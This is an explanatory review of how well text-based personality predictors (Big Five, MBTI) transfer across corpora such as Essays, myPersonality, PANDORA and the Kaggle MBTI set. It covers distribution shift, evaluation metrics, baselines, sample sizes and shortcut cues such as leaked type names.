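# How well text-based personality and trait predictors work on new kinds of text

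## What trait predictors are and how they are trained

A trait predictor is a model that uses a person's text to estimate a psychological trait, such as how outgoing or anxious the writer is. Such models date back to 2005. To build one, researchers gather a corpus (a collection of texts from one kind of source), obtain a trait score for each writer, and fit a model that maps the texts to the scores. They then measure its in-domain accuracy by testing it on writers from the same corpus whose texts were not used to fit it. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) reviewed 220 papers on predicting personality from digital records and found that most reported nothing beyond this kind of test.

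Someone who already has questionnaire scores for a group has little need to estimate them from text, so users usually apply a predictor to people and writing that were not part of its training. Novikov and colleagues mention two cases from 2019, in which Kern and colleagues ran an existing tool on Twitter profiles to compare occupations and Calefato and colleagues ran one on a group of software developers. In such cases, a model trained on one collection of text (the training corpus) has to work on another (the target corpus). Its accuracy on the target corpus, called cross-corpus accuracy, tends to be lower than its in-domain accuracy, and researchers disagree about why.

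### Traits and labels

Most trait predictors estimate the Big Five: openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (organisation, self-discipline), extraversion (sociability, assertiveness), agreeableness (empathy, cooperativeness) and neuroticism (emotional instability). The scheme is based on the idea that everyday language has words for any important difference between people. *On Text-based Personality Computing* (Fang, Giachanou and colleagues, 2022) describes how several research groups collected such words in English and asked people to rate how well each one described them. The groups then used factor analysis to find ratings that rise and fall together, and repeatedly found five clusters. Questionnaires with 15 to 240 items score a person on a continuous scale for each trait.

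The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) assigns people one letter from each of four either-or pairs (extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, judging or perceiving), giving a four-letter type such as INFP. Fang and colleagues advise against it because a two-way split discards information and because the scheme grew out of theory with little empirical support. Researchers still use it largely because people like to post their types online, which provides ready-made labels. MBTI types overlap with the Big Five traits, although no MBTI pair corresponds to neuroticism. In *PANDORA Talks*, Gjurković, Karan and colleagues (2020) compared both kinds of score for 393 Reddit users. Being an introvert type correlated at −0.75 with Big Five extraversion, a perceiving type at −0.58 with conscientiousness, a thinking type at −0.55 with agreeableness and an intuitive type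 at 0.43 with openness.

A label is the score that a model learns to reproduce. A self-report label comes from the writer's own questionnaire, and an observer label comes from other people who judged the writer or the text. Close acquaintances agree fairly well with self-reports, but strangers agree with each other much more than they agree with the person they are judging. *Using Linguistic Cues for the Automatic Recognition of Personality* (Mairesse, Walker and colleagues, 2007) cites a study by Gill and Oberlander in which observers' ratings of neuroticism correlated negatively with the writers' own.

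Observer labels are also easier to predict, probably because the observers and the model use the same material. Mairesse and colleagues got better results with models trained on observer ratings than with models trained on self-reports. Novikov and colleagues found correlations as high as 0.83 with observers' ratings of extraversion in recordings of group meetings. A high score against observer labels therefore means that the model reproduces the impression a person makes, which is a weaker achievement than predicting what the person would report in a questionnaire.

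### The corpora that recur

Four collections turn up again and again, and they differ in almost everything that could affect how people write.

Essays is the oldest of these datasets. Psychology students had 20 minutes to write whatever came to mind, then filled in the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire in which people rate how well a series of descriptions fits them. Mairesse and colleagues count 2,479 essays and 1.9 million words. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) used a version with 2,467 essays, a median length of 726 words, and a high or low label on each trait that splits the students almost evenly. Novikov and colleagues note that the two papers researchers credit for the corpus both report at least two essays per student, so one student's writing could end up in both the training and test data.

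myPersonality began as a Facebook app. Users took personality questionnaires in it, and some of them agreed to donate their Facebook data, including status updates they had written for their friends. The full collection was very large: one study counted 115,864 English-language users with Big Five scores. Its owners stopped sharing it in 2018. Most later work relies on a sample of 250 users that a workshop released in 2013, and nearly 30 of the papers in the 2021 review used it. The name can therefore refer to a huge corpus or a tiny one, and results on the tiny one swing wildly. For one study from 2020, Novikov and colleagues worked out correlations on the 250 users that ranged from 0.54 for extraversion down to −0.43 for neuroticism.

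PANDORA consists of 17.6 million comments that 10,288 pseudonymous Reddit users wrote for other users, on any topic they liked. Gjurković and colleagues took MBTI types for 9,084 of them from flairs, the short self-descriptions that users attach to their names. Big Five scores were harder to get because users had taken about a dozen different online tests and posted the results in ordinary comments, as raw scores, percentiles or phrases like "rock-bottom". The team extracted the scores with search patterns, checked them by hand and converted them to percentiles. They excluded results from text-based prediction services to avoid training a new predictor on the output of an old one. That left 1,608 users with Big Five labels and about three million comments. These labels are second-hand self-reports, and nobody supervised the tests or checked what users chose to post.

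The Kaggle MBTI set, named after the data-sharing site that hosts it, contains posts from PersonalityCafe, a forum where people discuss personality types. According to a description reproduced by the data catalogue Baselight, it covers more than 8,600 people, each with a four-letter type and excerpts from their last 50 posts. Members supplied their own types, and they had come to the forum to discuss personality types, which are also what the labels record. This overlap between topic and label is greater than in any of the other three corpora.

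### From a text to a score

One student in Essays, who scored as extremely introverted, wrote, "I want internet access in my room, I don't have it yet". Three kinds of predictor process this clause and the rest of the essay differently.

The oldest kind counts words. A program such as Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) holds lists of words in categories, and for each category it computes the share of the text that belongs to it. Of the 12 words in the clause, three are first-person singular ("I", "my", "I"), a share of 25%, and one is a negation, about 8%. Over the whole essay the shares become more stable. A regression then combines them:

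ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here ŷ is the predicted trait score, each x is the share of words in one category, and each b is a weight. Fitting means choosing the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores across the training writers. Anyone can inspect the weights afterwards. In Pennebaker and King's original work on student essays, writers high in neuroticism used more first-person singular pronouns and more negative emotion words, so this student's "I" would slightly raise the neuroticism estimate. The correlations behind such weights are small, and word order does not affect the prediction. Researchers can also replace the categories with individual words and short phrases. This captures more, but "internet access" can then get its own weight, which may reflect student housing more than personality.

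A fine-tuned transformer starts from a language model that already encodes a good deal about English. BERT, a widely used example, learned by filling in hidden words in large amounts of general text. The model splits the student's essay into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every vector using the others, so "access" next to "internet" ends up with different numbers from "access" to a building. Researchers take a summary vector from the last layer, add a small output layer that converts it into trait scores, and adjust the weights of the whole network on labelled writers. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so they have to cut or split most of the essays. The small number of labels is a larger difficulty, because RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, has about 125 million adjustable weights and Essays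 has fewer than 2,500 writers to train them on.

Some researchers keep the transformer's weights fixed and train only a smaller network on the vectors it produces. Maharjan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, did this with 935,102 PANDORA posts. They split the data by post rather than by writer, so posts by one writer could fall into both the training and the test set. A model can then score well by learning individual writers' habits, so its score is higher than it would be on new writers from the same forum.

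A prompted language model is not fitted to labelled writers. Instead, the researcher pastes the essay below a written instruction and asks for a score, a method called zero-shot prediction. Di Cursi and colleagues told their models to answer 1 if a given trait was present in the text and 0 if not. Maharjan and colleagues told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to act as an expert psychologist, listed facets of each trait, such as anxiety and impulsiveness for neuroticism, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. The instruction plays the role that weights play in a regression, and it can be a poor match for the data. In the PANDORA experiment, the instruction described the input as a person's responses to five questions, although the model was given Reddit posts. Di Cursi and colleagues told their models to evaluate the content of the text and not the person, but scored the answers against labels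 that described the person.

### The usual in-domain level

Published results range from chance to perfect, so it is hard to give a typical figure. Novikov and colleagues made the most careful attempt to find one. They searched until new queries found almost no further papers, collected more than 800 candidates, and kept 220 from 2017 onwards. They then checked whether each paper reported separate phases for training (setting the weights), validation (choosing between versions of the model) and testing (measuring the chosen version on untouched data). Without that separation, researchers can keep adjusting a model until it happens to fit the test set. Only 44 of the 220 papers (20%) reported all three phases.

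They dropped a further 20, mostly because the papers reported only average errors, which do not convert into correlations. To put the remaining 24 on one scale they simulated pairs of true and predicted scores, ten million for each possible correlation, and looked up which correlation would produce the accuracy that a paper had reported. When the two classes are equal in size, the simulation has an exact counterpart:

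accuracy = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of r = 0.48 corresponds to 66% accuracy in predicting whether a trait score is high or low, where guessing gives 50%. The conversion assumes that scores follow a bell curve and often that the two classes are equal in size. A few converted correlations were negative, probably because a corpus did not meet those assumptions.

Their credible upper limit for agreement with self-reports is between 0.42 and 0.48, depending on the trait. They excluded a few higher claims, including a study that reported perfect classification on three of the five traits, which is implausible because people's own answers vary when they retake a test. The limit may still be too high for text alone. Some of the best results also used pictures or other profile data, and the strongest text-only result, from Lynn and colleagues in 2020 on the full myPersonality corpus, used correlations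 already adjusted upwards for noise in the questionnaires.

When people take the same questionnaire twice, some weeks apart, their two scores correlate at roughly 0.67 to 0.85. If the errors are random, a predictor that recovered the true trait exactly would correlate with the questionnaire at the square root of those values, about 0.82 to 0.92. Actual predictors reach about half that correlation, so noise in the questionnaire scores does not explain why the limit is so low.

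More recent figures are no higher. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (Gjurković, 2025) reports correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for the Big Five on PANDORA, with extraversion the easiest trait to predict, though some of these experiments date from the 2020 paper. Models trained on the same corpus identified gender with more than 90% accuracy and estimated age with correlations of up to 0.7, so the comments contain plenty of information about their writers, but only a weak signal of personality. For Essays, Di Cursi and colleagues put the accuracy of the best trained predictors at 55 to 65%.

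Reported results on the Kaggle set are much better. *Predicting judging-perceiving of Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) in online social forum* lists three earlier studies, from 2017 and 2018, with accuracies between 68% and 91% on the four pairs. Part of the difference may be that communities that discuss types online attract some types much more than others, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. For example, always predicting "introvert" would be correct for 79% of PANDORA's MBTI users.

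### Three ways a new corpus can differ

A trait predictor uses a person's text, x, to predict their trait score, y. It is trained on one corpus to estimate P(y|x), the distribution of scores among people who produce a given text. The corpus also has a distribution of texts, P(x), and a distribution of scores, P(y). The predictor can go wrong on another corpus in three ways, which often occur together.

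**Covariate shift** means that P(x) differs while P(y|x) stays the same. Texts in the Essays dataset are about student life and have a median length of 726 words, while the PANDORA comments in Di Cursi and colleagues' sample may be about anything and have a median length of 25 words. Even if a given text indicated the same level of neuroticism wherever it appeared, the model would still have to score kinds of text that were rare or absent in its training data, and its estimates for them would be little better than extrapolation.

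**Label shift** means that P(y), the distribution of trait levels, differs between the two corpora. In its pure form, people at a given trait level write the same way in both, so P(x|y) is unchanged. The Reddit users in PANDORA have an average extraversion percentile of 37.4 and an average openness percentile of 62.5, whereas a test's comparison group would average about 50. A predictor fitted to such a comparison group predicts scores closer to 50 when the text contains little information about the trait, so it would overestimate these users' extraversion by up to 13 points on average. It could still rank them in roughly the right order. By Bayes' rule, a change in P(y) also changes P(y|x), but only through the base rates, so someone who knows the new base rates can correct for it.

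**Concept shift** is a change in P(y|x) that occurs when people express a trait differently, so the same words correspond to different trait levels. Mairesse and colleagues report an example from Mehl and colleagues, who recorded snippets of people's daily conversation. Frequent use of "you" correlated with high conscientiousness in men and low conscientiousness in women. A predictor fitted to men would therefore raise its conscientiousness estimate for every woman who often said "you", when it should lower it. Adjusting for women's average score would not fix this error.

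Moving a predictor from Essays to PANDORA changes the texts, the spread of scores, and perhaps what the cues mean. It also replaces one supervised questionnaire with a dozen online tests. A single cross-corpus accuracy figure combines all these effects.

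## How a fall in accuracy is measured

Suppose a predictor of extraversion correlates at 0.4 with questionnaire scores in its training corpus and at 0.2 in a new one. One researcher could correctly report that the predictor lost half its accuracy, another that it lost seven percentage points, and a third that it is now worse than no predictor. The table below gives invented figures for this case, on a questionnaire scale from 1 to 5 where true scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.7. In both corpora, the standard deviation of the predictions is 0.4 times that of the true scores. In the new corpus, the predictions are also too high by an average of half the true scores' standard deviation.

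| Measure | Training corpus | New corpus | Rule that ignores the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson r | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| R² | 0.16 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error (scale points) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy, high or low half | 63% | 56% | 50% |

Published figures are hard to compare because studies report different measures. Of the 218 studies Novikov and colleagues examined, 96 reported accuracy, 40 of them with no other measure, while only 32 reported a correlation and 17 reported R².

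### Ranking people and estimating their scores

Pearson's r is the covariance of predicted and true scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1. Adding ten points to every prediction, or doubling every prediction, leaves r unchanged, so r measures how well a predictor orders people but not whether the scores themselves are right. If predicted and true scores follow a joint bell curve, an r of 0.3 means that when two people are picked at random, the one with the higher predicted score will also have the higher true score about 60% of the time.

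R² depends on the size of the errors as well:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a person's true score, ŷ is the predicted score and ȳ is the average true score in the corpus under test. A perfect predictor gets 1. A predictor that gives everyone the average score gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value, with no lower limit. Some researchers use R² to mean the square of r, which can never be negative, so readers have to check which one a paper uses.

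The link between r and R² comes from splitting up the squared error. Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, sets out the algebra for weather forecasts, and it holds for any kind of prediction. Write s for the standard deviation of the true scores and s′ for that of the predictions. The average squared error is then

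(gap between the two means)² + s′² + s² − 2rs′s

Dividing by s² puts everything on the scale of the true scores. Let k = s′/s, the spread of the predictions relative to the true scores, and let b be the gap in means divided by s. The average squared error becomes b² + k² + 1 − 2rk, and subtracting it from 1 gives

R² = 2rk − k² − b²

A hypothetical predictor has r = 0.3, predictions as widely spread as the true scores (k = 1), and an average prediction half a standard deviation away from the average true score (b = 0.5). Its R² is 0.6 − 1 − 0.25 = −0.65, which means its mean squared error is 65% larger than if it had predicted the average true score for everyone. It still puts 60% of pairs of people in the right order.

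Most of that loss comes from the spread. Antonio shows that, for a given r, the squared error is smallest when k = r, so a predictor with r = 0.3 should spread its predictions only 30% as widely as the true scores. With that spread and no gap in means, its R² would be r², or 0.09. Once k is more than twice r, the predictions have a larger squared error than giving everyone the true average score, even if there is no gap in means. A predictor fitted to its training corpus usually has about the right spread there. If r then halves on a new corpus and the spread stays the same, k is twice r and the predictions no longer reduce the error, as in the table above.

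A negative R² on a new corpus, such as the one in a 2019 study of a Swedish forum, can therefore occur because the predictions have the wrong average, are too spread out, no longer rank people correctly, or have a mixture of these problems. Recalibration can correct the first two but not the third. Reporting r, k and b separately lets readers see which problems are present.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between predicted and true scores, in either direction. It is in the units of the questionnaire, so an error of 0.5 is large on a scale from 1 to 5 and tiny on a scale from 1 to 100. It also makes weak predictors look better than they are, because most people score near the average and a guess near the average is usually close. Novikov and colleagues could not judge a 2018 test of a Facebook-trained predictor on Twitter because the study reported only squared error, which has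 the same weakness.

A 2016 contest on first impressions from video made the error harder to interpret by subtracting it from 1 and calling the result "mean accuracy". Suppose trait scores range from 0 to 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.15. Predicting the average for everyone would give a "mean accuracy" of 88.0%, while a perfectly calibrated predictor with r = 0.3 would reach 88.6%. At least one review of the field has confused this figure with ordinary classification accuracy.

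### Sorting people into high and low

Accuracy in the ordinary sense is the share of people whom a predictor puts in the correct class. If the true and predicted scores follow a joint bell curve and researchers split each at its median, accuracy equals ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the scores. This formula gives exactly the relationship that Novikov and colleagues simulated. It is the sum of two equal probabilities, that both scores lie above their medians and that both lie below. Each is ¼ + arcsin(r)/(2π), a result that *Palindromic Bernoulli distributions* (2015) credits to Sheppard (1898).

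A correlation (r) of 0.4 corresponds to 63% accuracy and an r of 0.2 to 56%, so a drop of seven points can mean that the correlation has halved. The loss is easier to see after subtracting the 50% that guessing would achieve, because accuracy then falls from 13 points above chance to 6.

The formula assumes that the researcher resets the cut-off for the new corpus. If the predictions in the table's new corpus keep their upward error and the researcher splits them at the median of the true scores, about 89% of people are classed as high and accuracy drops to about 53%. Accuracy also depends on which people are included. Some studies remove everyone with a middling score and classify only the extremes. With r = 0.4, keeping only the top and bottom quarters of true scores raises accuracy from 63% to about 71% for the same predictor.

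Accuracy figures are most confusing when the classes are unequal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only 20% of people are "high" and the predictor gives that label to the 20% with the highest predicted scores. It is right for 75% of people when r = 0.4 and for 71% when r = 0.2. Both figures are higher than the 63% and 56% from equal classes, but lower than the 80% that would come from labelling everyone "low".

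Corpora differ widely in how evenly their texts are divided between classes. Di Cursi and colleagues split PANDORA with a cut-off meant to pick out people with strong traits, which left 82% of its texts in the "absent" class for conscientiousness. In Essays, the largest class on any trait holds 53%. For conscientiousness, an accuracy of 60% would be slightly better than always guessing the largest class on Essays, but much worse on PANDORA. The difference between a predictor's accuracies on the two corpora is therefore almost useless as a measure of how well it transfers.

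Macro-F1 is a partial remedy. For each class, precision is the share of the predictor's assignments to that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that it finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of the classes, so a small class counts as much as a large one. A predictor that always answers "absent" for conscientiousness on PANDORA gets an F1 of 0.90 for "absent" and 0 for "present", so its macro-F1 is 0.45.

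Macro-F1 can still hide a large difference in how well a predictor does on each class. Di Cursi and colleagues give the example of a predictor that correctly labels 400 of 500 "high" people but only 200 of 500 "low" people. (They put its accuracy at 80%, but 600 correct out of 1,000 is 60%.) Its macro-F1 is 0.58, close to the 0.60 of a predictor that gets 300 right in each class, even though it mislabels most of the low scorers. They therefore recommend reporting recall for each class. This matters even more on a new corpus, where a shift in the predictions can put nearly everyone in one class.

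### Three chance levels

A predictor's score means little unless the reader knows how well a rule that ignores the text would have scored on the same people. Three such rules are useful, and some are much harder to beat than others.

The simplest baseline for classification is to always predict the most common class. If a predictor reliably beats this baseline, its labels must contain some information about the true classes, because labels unrelated to the truth cannot beat it on average. Scoring below the baseline is much weaker evidence that the labels contain no information. The invented predictor with r = 0.4 scored 75%, against 80% for the baseline, even though its predictions contained information about the trait.

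For numerical scores, the equivalent baseline is to predict the average for everyone, which gives an R² of zero. By the formula above, R² can be positive only if r is positive and the errors in average and spread are small enough, so a positive R² shows that the predicted scores are useful as numbers and not only as a ranking. This test is demanding on a new corpus because the baseline uses the target corpus's average, which a user without questionnaire scores does not know. Hydrologists have argued about this baseline for decades. Jawad, Gupta and colleagues (2026) recount in *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric to Account for System Non-Stationarity* that critics thought the long-term average flow of a strongly seasonal river was too easy to beat, and proposed the average for each calendar day instead.

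Age and gender play a role similar to the seasons. Both are related to personality and are much easier to predict from text than personality is. Suppose women score half a standard deviation higher than men on neuroticism in some corpus (an invented figure), and half the writers are women. A predictor that used only gender, which it recognised with 90% accuracy, would correlate at about 0.19 with neuroticism. That is close to the bottom of the 0.2 to 0.4 range that Gjurković reported for the Big Five on PANDORA, where models do identify gender with more than 90% accuracy.

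The third rule therefore predicts the trait from age and gender alone. To apply it, researchers fit one model on age and gender and another that adds the text-based score, then compare the two on the target corpus. They can also calculate r separately for men and women of similar age. If r falls to zero within these groups, the predictor has been estimating demographics. If the model with the text-based score does better, the text adds information about the trait beyond age and gender, though other group differences, such as education or native language, could still explain the improvement. Few studies make even this comparison.

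A predictor can also lose much of its correlation on a new corpus just because the writers there are all of a similar age, or nearly all men. The predictor can then no longer draw on differences in age or gender, which were never specific to the trait.

### How many people a test needs

Correlations on new corpora are often small, and small correlations need large samples. The number of people needed to detect a correlation r with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

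n = (2.80 / artanh r)² + 3

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, close to r itself when r is small. For r = 0.4 the answer is 47 people. For r = 0.15 it is about 346. A study that tests a predictor with a true r of 0.15 on 120 people would miss the correlation nearly two times out of three.

Small test sets also explain why results on the 250-user myPersonality sample can vary so much. Holding out a tenth of the sample for testing gives a test set of 25 people, on which a predictor with no ability will produce correlations between about −0.4 and 0.4 in 95% of tests.

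Measuring a fall in accuracy is harder than detecting a correlation, because both the old and new accuracies are uncertain. Detecting a drop in correlation from 0.4 to 0.2 between two separate groups with 80% probability takes about 325 people in each group. In *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) had 120 people and found no significant difference between correlations of 0.25 on Facebook and 0.08 in text messages for one of their depression models. That result is compatible with either no loss of accuracy or a nearly total loss. To show that two accuracies are practically equal, researchers need to say in advance how large a loss would matter and collect enough data to rule out a loss of that size.

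In a large sample, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal About Depression and Anxiety* (2019) reports that a Facebook-trained model's predictions on Twitter correlated at 0.12 with depression and 0.20 with anxiety, and calls both results highly significant. This means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but a correlation of 0.12 corresponds to only 54% accuracy when the two classes are the same size.

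### What each test design can show

The weakest common design splits texts at random, as Maharjan and colleagues did with PANDORA, so one person's posts can appear in both the training and the test set. Novikov and colleagues report a similar overlap in the 2016 video contest, where more than 80% of the validation and test clips came from the same videos as clips in the training set.

Researchers measure a fall in accuracy from a starting point called in-domain accuracy, which they estimate by testing a model on people whose texts were not used to train it. They usually do this with k-fold cross-validation, which *Using Machine Learning to Advance Personality Assessment and Theory* (Bleidorn and Hopwood, 2019) describes as standard in personality prediction. They divide the people into five to ten equal groups, train the model on all but one, test it on the remaining group, repeat until every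 group has been the test group, and average the results.

A predictor's fall in accuracy on a new corpus will look too large if its original accuracy was overestimated. *External validation of machine learning models* (Gallitto, Englert and colleagues, 2025) explains how cross-validated results become inflated even when researchers are careful. For example, a team may try many ways of cleaning the data and keep the one that scores best, or standardise features using the whole dataset, including the people held out for testing.

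Leave-one-corpus-out testing extends the same idea to whole corpora. With Essays, myPersonality and PANDORA, a team would train on two and test on the third, repeating this until each corpus had been the test set once. This design comes closest to the situation of a user with an unfamiliar collection of texts. However, three corpora provide only three examples of what a new corpus can be like, even if each contains thousands of people. The texts, writers and questionnaires also all change at once, so the design measures the loss in accuracy without showing what caused it.

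Testing the same people on two platforms, as Liu and colleagues did, rules out differences between populations as the cause of a lower correlation on one platform, because the writers and their questionnaire scores stay the same. The correlation could still differ because of what people write on each platform or how much they write. These samples tend to be small because participants have to provide texts from both platforms, and the results don't show how well a predictor would work on a new population.

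In all of these designs, researchers can adjust the model after seeing the test results. To prevent this, Gallitto and colleagues propose "registered models", in which a team trains a model freely, publicly deposits the finished version with all its weights and processing steps, and only then collects the data for the final test. They say that only around 10% of predictive modelling studies test a model on external data.

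Gu, Kjell and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry With Large Language Models*. In August 2020 they recruited 963 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. The participants answered questions about whether they had been depressed or worried over the previous two weeks, by choosing words from a list or by writing words, phrases or a paragraph, and filled in four standard questionnaires. The team converted the answers to vectors with RoBERTa-large, a transformer, and fitted regressions to predict the questionnaire scores from them. They then registered the models and a prediction that the correlations would exceed 0.50, and tested the models on 145 new people in January 2024.

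The correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.79. On average they were 0.02 higher than in cross-validation, so accuracy did not fall. This is good evidence that a carefully evaluated model can keep its accuracy with new people more than three years later, but not that it can do so on a new corpus, because the participants came from the same website and answered the same questions. The task was also easier than personality prediction, because people who have just been asked whether they are depressed will write about what the questionnaire measures, whereas someone posting on Reddit has no reason to mention how conscientious they are.

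The study also illustrates that r does not measure error in the average prediction. The average score on one of the depression questionnaires, the PHQ-9, was 11.56 in the first group and 8.25 in the second, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. If the predictions had stayed around the first group's average, R² would have been about 0.22 lower than with the correct average, but r would have been the same. Gu and colleagues measured accuracy by correlation, which cannot show whether the predicted scores fell along with the true ones.

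### Validating a predictor like a questionnaire

A psychologist who publishes a new questionnaire has to show more than agreement with an older one. Low, Mair and colleagues argue in *Text Psychometrics* that text models should meet the same requirements, and they call the current double standard "psychometric bias". These requirements include reliability (the same person gets similar scores on different occasions), content validity (the model covers the full range of ways in which people express a trait), discriminant validity (scores for different traits stay distinct) and fairness across groups. They add robustness to dataset shift, which can be tested by training a model on texts from 2021 and testing it on texts from 2024.

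These checks can expose problems that a correlation misses. Gu and colleagues' models did well on correlation, but their predictions of depression and anxiety from all the answers correlated with each other at 0.93, compared with 0.82 for the questionnaires, so the models were partly measuring general distress. Their scores were also less stable than the questionnaires'. Predictions from a single answer format correlated at 0.52 to 0.75 over two weeks, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for the questionnaires.

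Personality predictors blur traits together in the same way. Bleidorn and Hopwood describe one built from the language of 66,732 Facebook users. Its estimates of different Big Five traits correlated with each other at 0.29 on average, compared with 0.19 for the users' own questionnaire scores. They also cite a cue with doubtful content validity, the length of a person's last name, which correlated with neuroticism at 0.18 in a study of 167 Facebook users. Last-name length would not belong in a neuroticism questionnaire, and there is little reason to expect the correlation to hold in another group of people.

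A predictor could keep a respectable correlation (r) with questionnaire scores on a new corpus even if its extraversion score now measured general cheerfulness. Researchers would notice this only if they compared each predicted trait with all five questionnaire scores, which they rarely do. Among the 220 papers in their review, Novikov and colleagues found one that examined discriminant validity and one that tested reliability in the conventional way. They describe only five that tested a predictor on another corpus or in another language.

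## The view that predictors learn the training corpus, not the trait

The simplest explanation for a fall in accuracy on a new corpus is that the predictor never measured the trait, and that the predictor learned features that correlated with the labels in its training corpus but had little to do with personality. A feature that predicts the label only because of how the corpus was assembled is called a shortcut cue.

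Many published results fit this view. Correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, the usual level on PANDORA, are low enough for a modest shortcut to produce all of them. Published accuracy is highest on the Kaggle MBTI set, where people discuss personality types, and much lower on Essays. If the view were entirely right, removing the shortcut cues would reduce in-domain accuracy to chance, predictions on a new corpus would not correlate with the trait, and models trained on different corpora would rely on different words. Researchers have tested each of these implications, though none perfectly.

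### How a model comes to rely on shortcut cues

Suppose a researcher collects posts from equal numbers of writers on a music festival forum and a programming forum, and the festival writers score 0.6 standard deviations higher on extraversion on average. A model that identified only the forum would correlate with extraversion at 0.3, because the correlation between group and score is half the difference when the two groups are equal in size. That would be a respectable result on PANDORA, even though the model could not distinguish outgoing writers from shy ones within either forum.

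Training leads to such a model in small steps. At the start all the weights are zero, and the model predicts the average score for everyone. The fitting procedure then changes the weight of each word j in proportion to

Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) xᵢⱼ

where yᵢ − ŷᵢ is the error for writer i and xᵢⱼ is how much more than average that writer uses the word. The sum is large when the people who use a word score higher than the model predicted. "Festival" gets a big increase because the festival forum is full of it and the programming forum is not. A real sign of extraversion, such as mentioning friends slightly more often, gets a small increase because it differs only a little between outgoing and shy writers. The formula contains no information about why a word goes with high scores.

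After a few training steps, the model has learned each forum's average trait score, which leaves less error for the weak cues to reduce. Researchers also tend to stop training early or penalise large weights, which favours any feature that removes a lot of error at once. A transformer has far more weights and combines words in more complicated ways, but the same kind of error signal adjusts its weights.

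A shortcut that appears in few training texts can still determine a model's predictions. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) trained models to tell positive from negative film reviews, using data in which certain actors' names appeared mostly in reviews of one kind. When 1% of the training reviews contained such a name, the models misclassified every test review that paired the name with the opposite sentiment. There was an effect even at 0.1%, and it persisted when the name sometimes appeared in reviews of both kinds.

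Testing on held-out writers from the same corpus cannot reveal the problem, because the shortcut works equally well for them. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes this point about fake news and sarcasm detectors, some of which relied on text length, and recommends testing on at least one other corpus. If the shortcut is missing from the new corpus, predictions cluster around one value. If it is present but unrelated to the trait, it adds noise. If it is associated with the opposite trait level, it pushes predictions in the wrong direction.

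In personality corpora, shortcut cues come from the topic of the text, the writer's community, and traces of how researchers obtained the labels. These traces are the easiest of the three to find and remove.

### Type names in forum posts, campus words in essays

Members of the PersonalityCafe forum often mention their own MBTI type in the posts in the Kaggle set, so the text can contain the label. Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025), in *Text speaks louder*, measured how much these mentions help prediction. They fine-tuned BERT on the original posts and on a version in which a placeholder replaced every type name and letter code, such as "INTJ". The replacements changed 1.6% of the words. As a control, they trained BERT on a third version with the same share of words masked at random.

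They scored the models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random member of one class than to a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column below shows how much of the advantage over guessing disappeared when the type names were removed.

| MBTI pair | Original posts | Random words masked | Type names masked | Advantage lost |
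|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion or extraversion | 0.739 | 0.729 | 0.596 | 60% |
| Intuition or sensing | 0.735 | 0.751 | 0.565 | 72% |
| Feeling or thinking | 0.816 | 0.814 | 0.744 | 23% |
| Judging or perceiving | 0.743 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 59% |

Random masking made almost no difference, so the drop came from masking the type names themselves. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden much of this drop. For intuition versus sensing, it fell only from 88.8% to 86.2%, because the two classes are so unequal in size.

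The masked posts still contained traces of the labels. The placeholder became the strongest sign of extraversion, presumably because extraverts on the forum mention types more often. Other strong signs included codes such as "7w6", from a rival personality scheme, the Enneagram, and abbreviations such as "ni" and "ti" that MBTI enthusiasts use for mental functions. The masked figures may therefore still be too high. On the other hand, the AUC figures may understate how well the models could rank people. AUC and accuracy are almost identical on Essays, where the classes are nearly equal, which suggests that the team calculated AUC from the models' final either-or answers.

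The feeling/thinking pair held up much better than the others. After masking, the strongest signs of a feeling type included "feel", "love" and a smiley, and the strongest signs of a thinking type included "logic", "argument" and "physics". These words fit the theory behind the types, but people who know the theory may also borrow its vocabulary to describe themselves.

For the Kaggle set, the corpus view is mostly right on three of the four pairs. High scores on this set are poor evidence that a method can detect personality. The team trained and tested each model on the same forum, so the experiment does not show what happens on other platforms. *Text speaks louder* names PANDORA as a suitable corpus for a follow-up, since its users write about many other subjects.

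Essays has no type names to leak, and the same team's models reached only 59% to 64% accuracy on it. The models relied on words that reflected student life. "Sorority" and "college" contributed most to predictions of high extraversion, and "homework" and "classes" counted towards conscientiousness. In a separate comparison of word frequencies, "pledge", probably a reference to joining a fraternity or sorority, was a sign of low neuroticism, and "squirrel" was a sign of low conscientiousness.

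Those frequency differences were small. The team expressed them as z-scores, where values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be due to chance. "Sorority" had a z-score of 1.8 for extraversion, while "ENFP" had one of −13.8 for introversion on the MBTI forum. Only five of the 50 words listed for Essays reached 2 ("home", "go", "going", "school" and "class"), and all five were signs of low openness.

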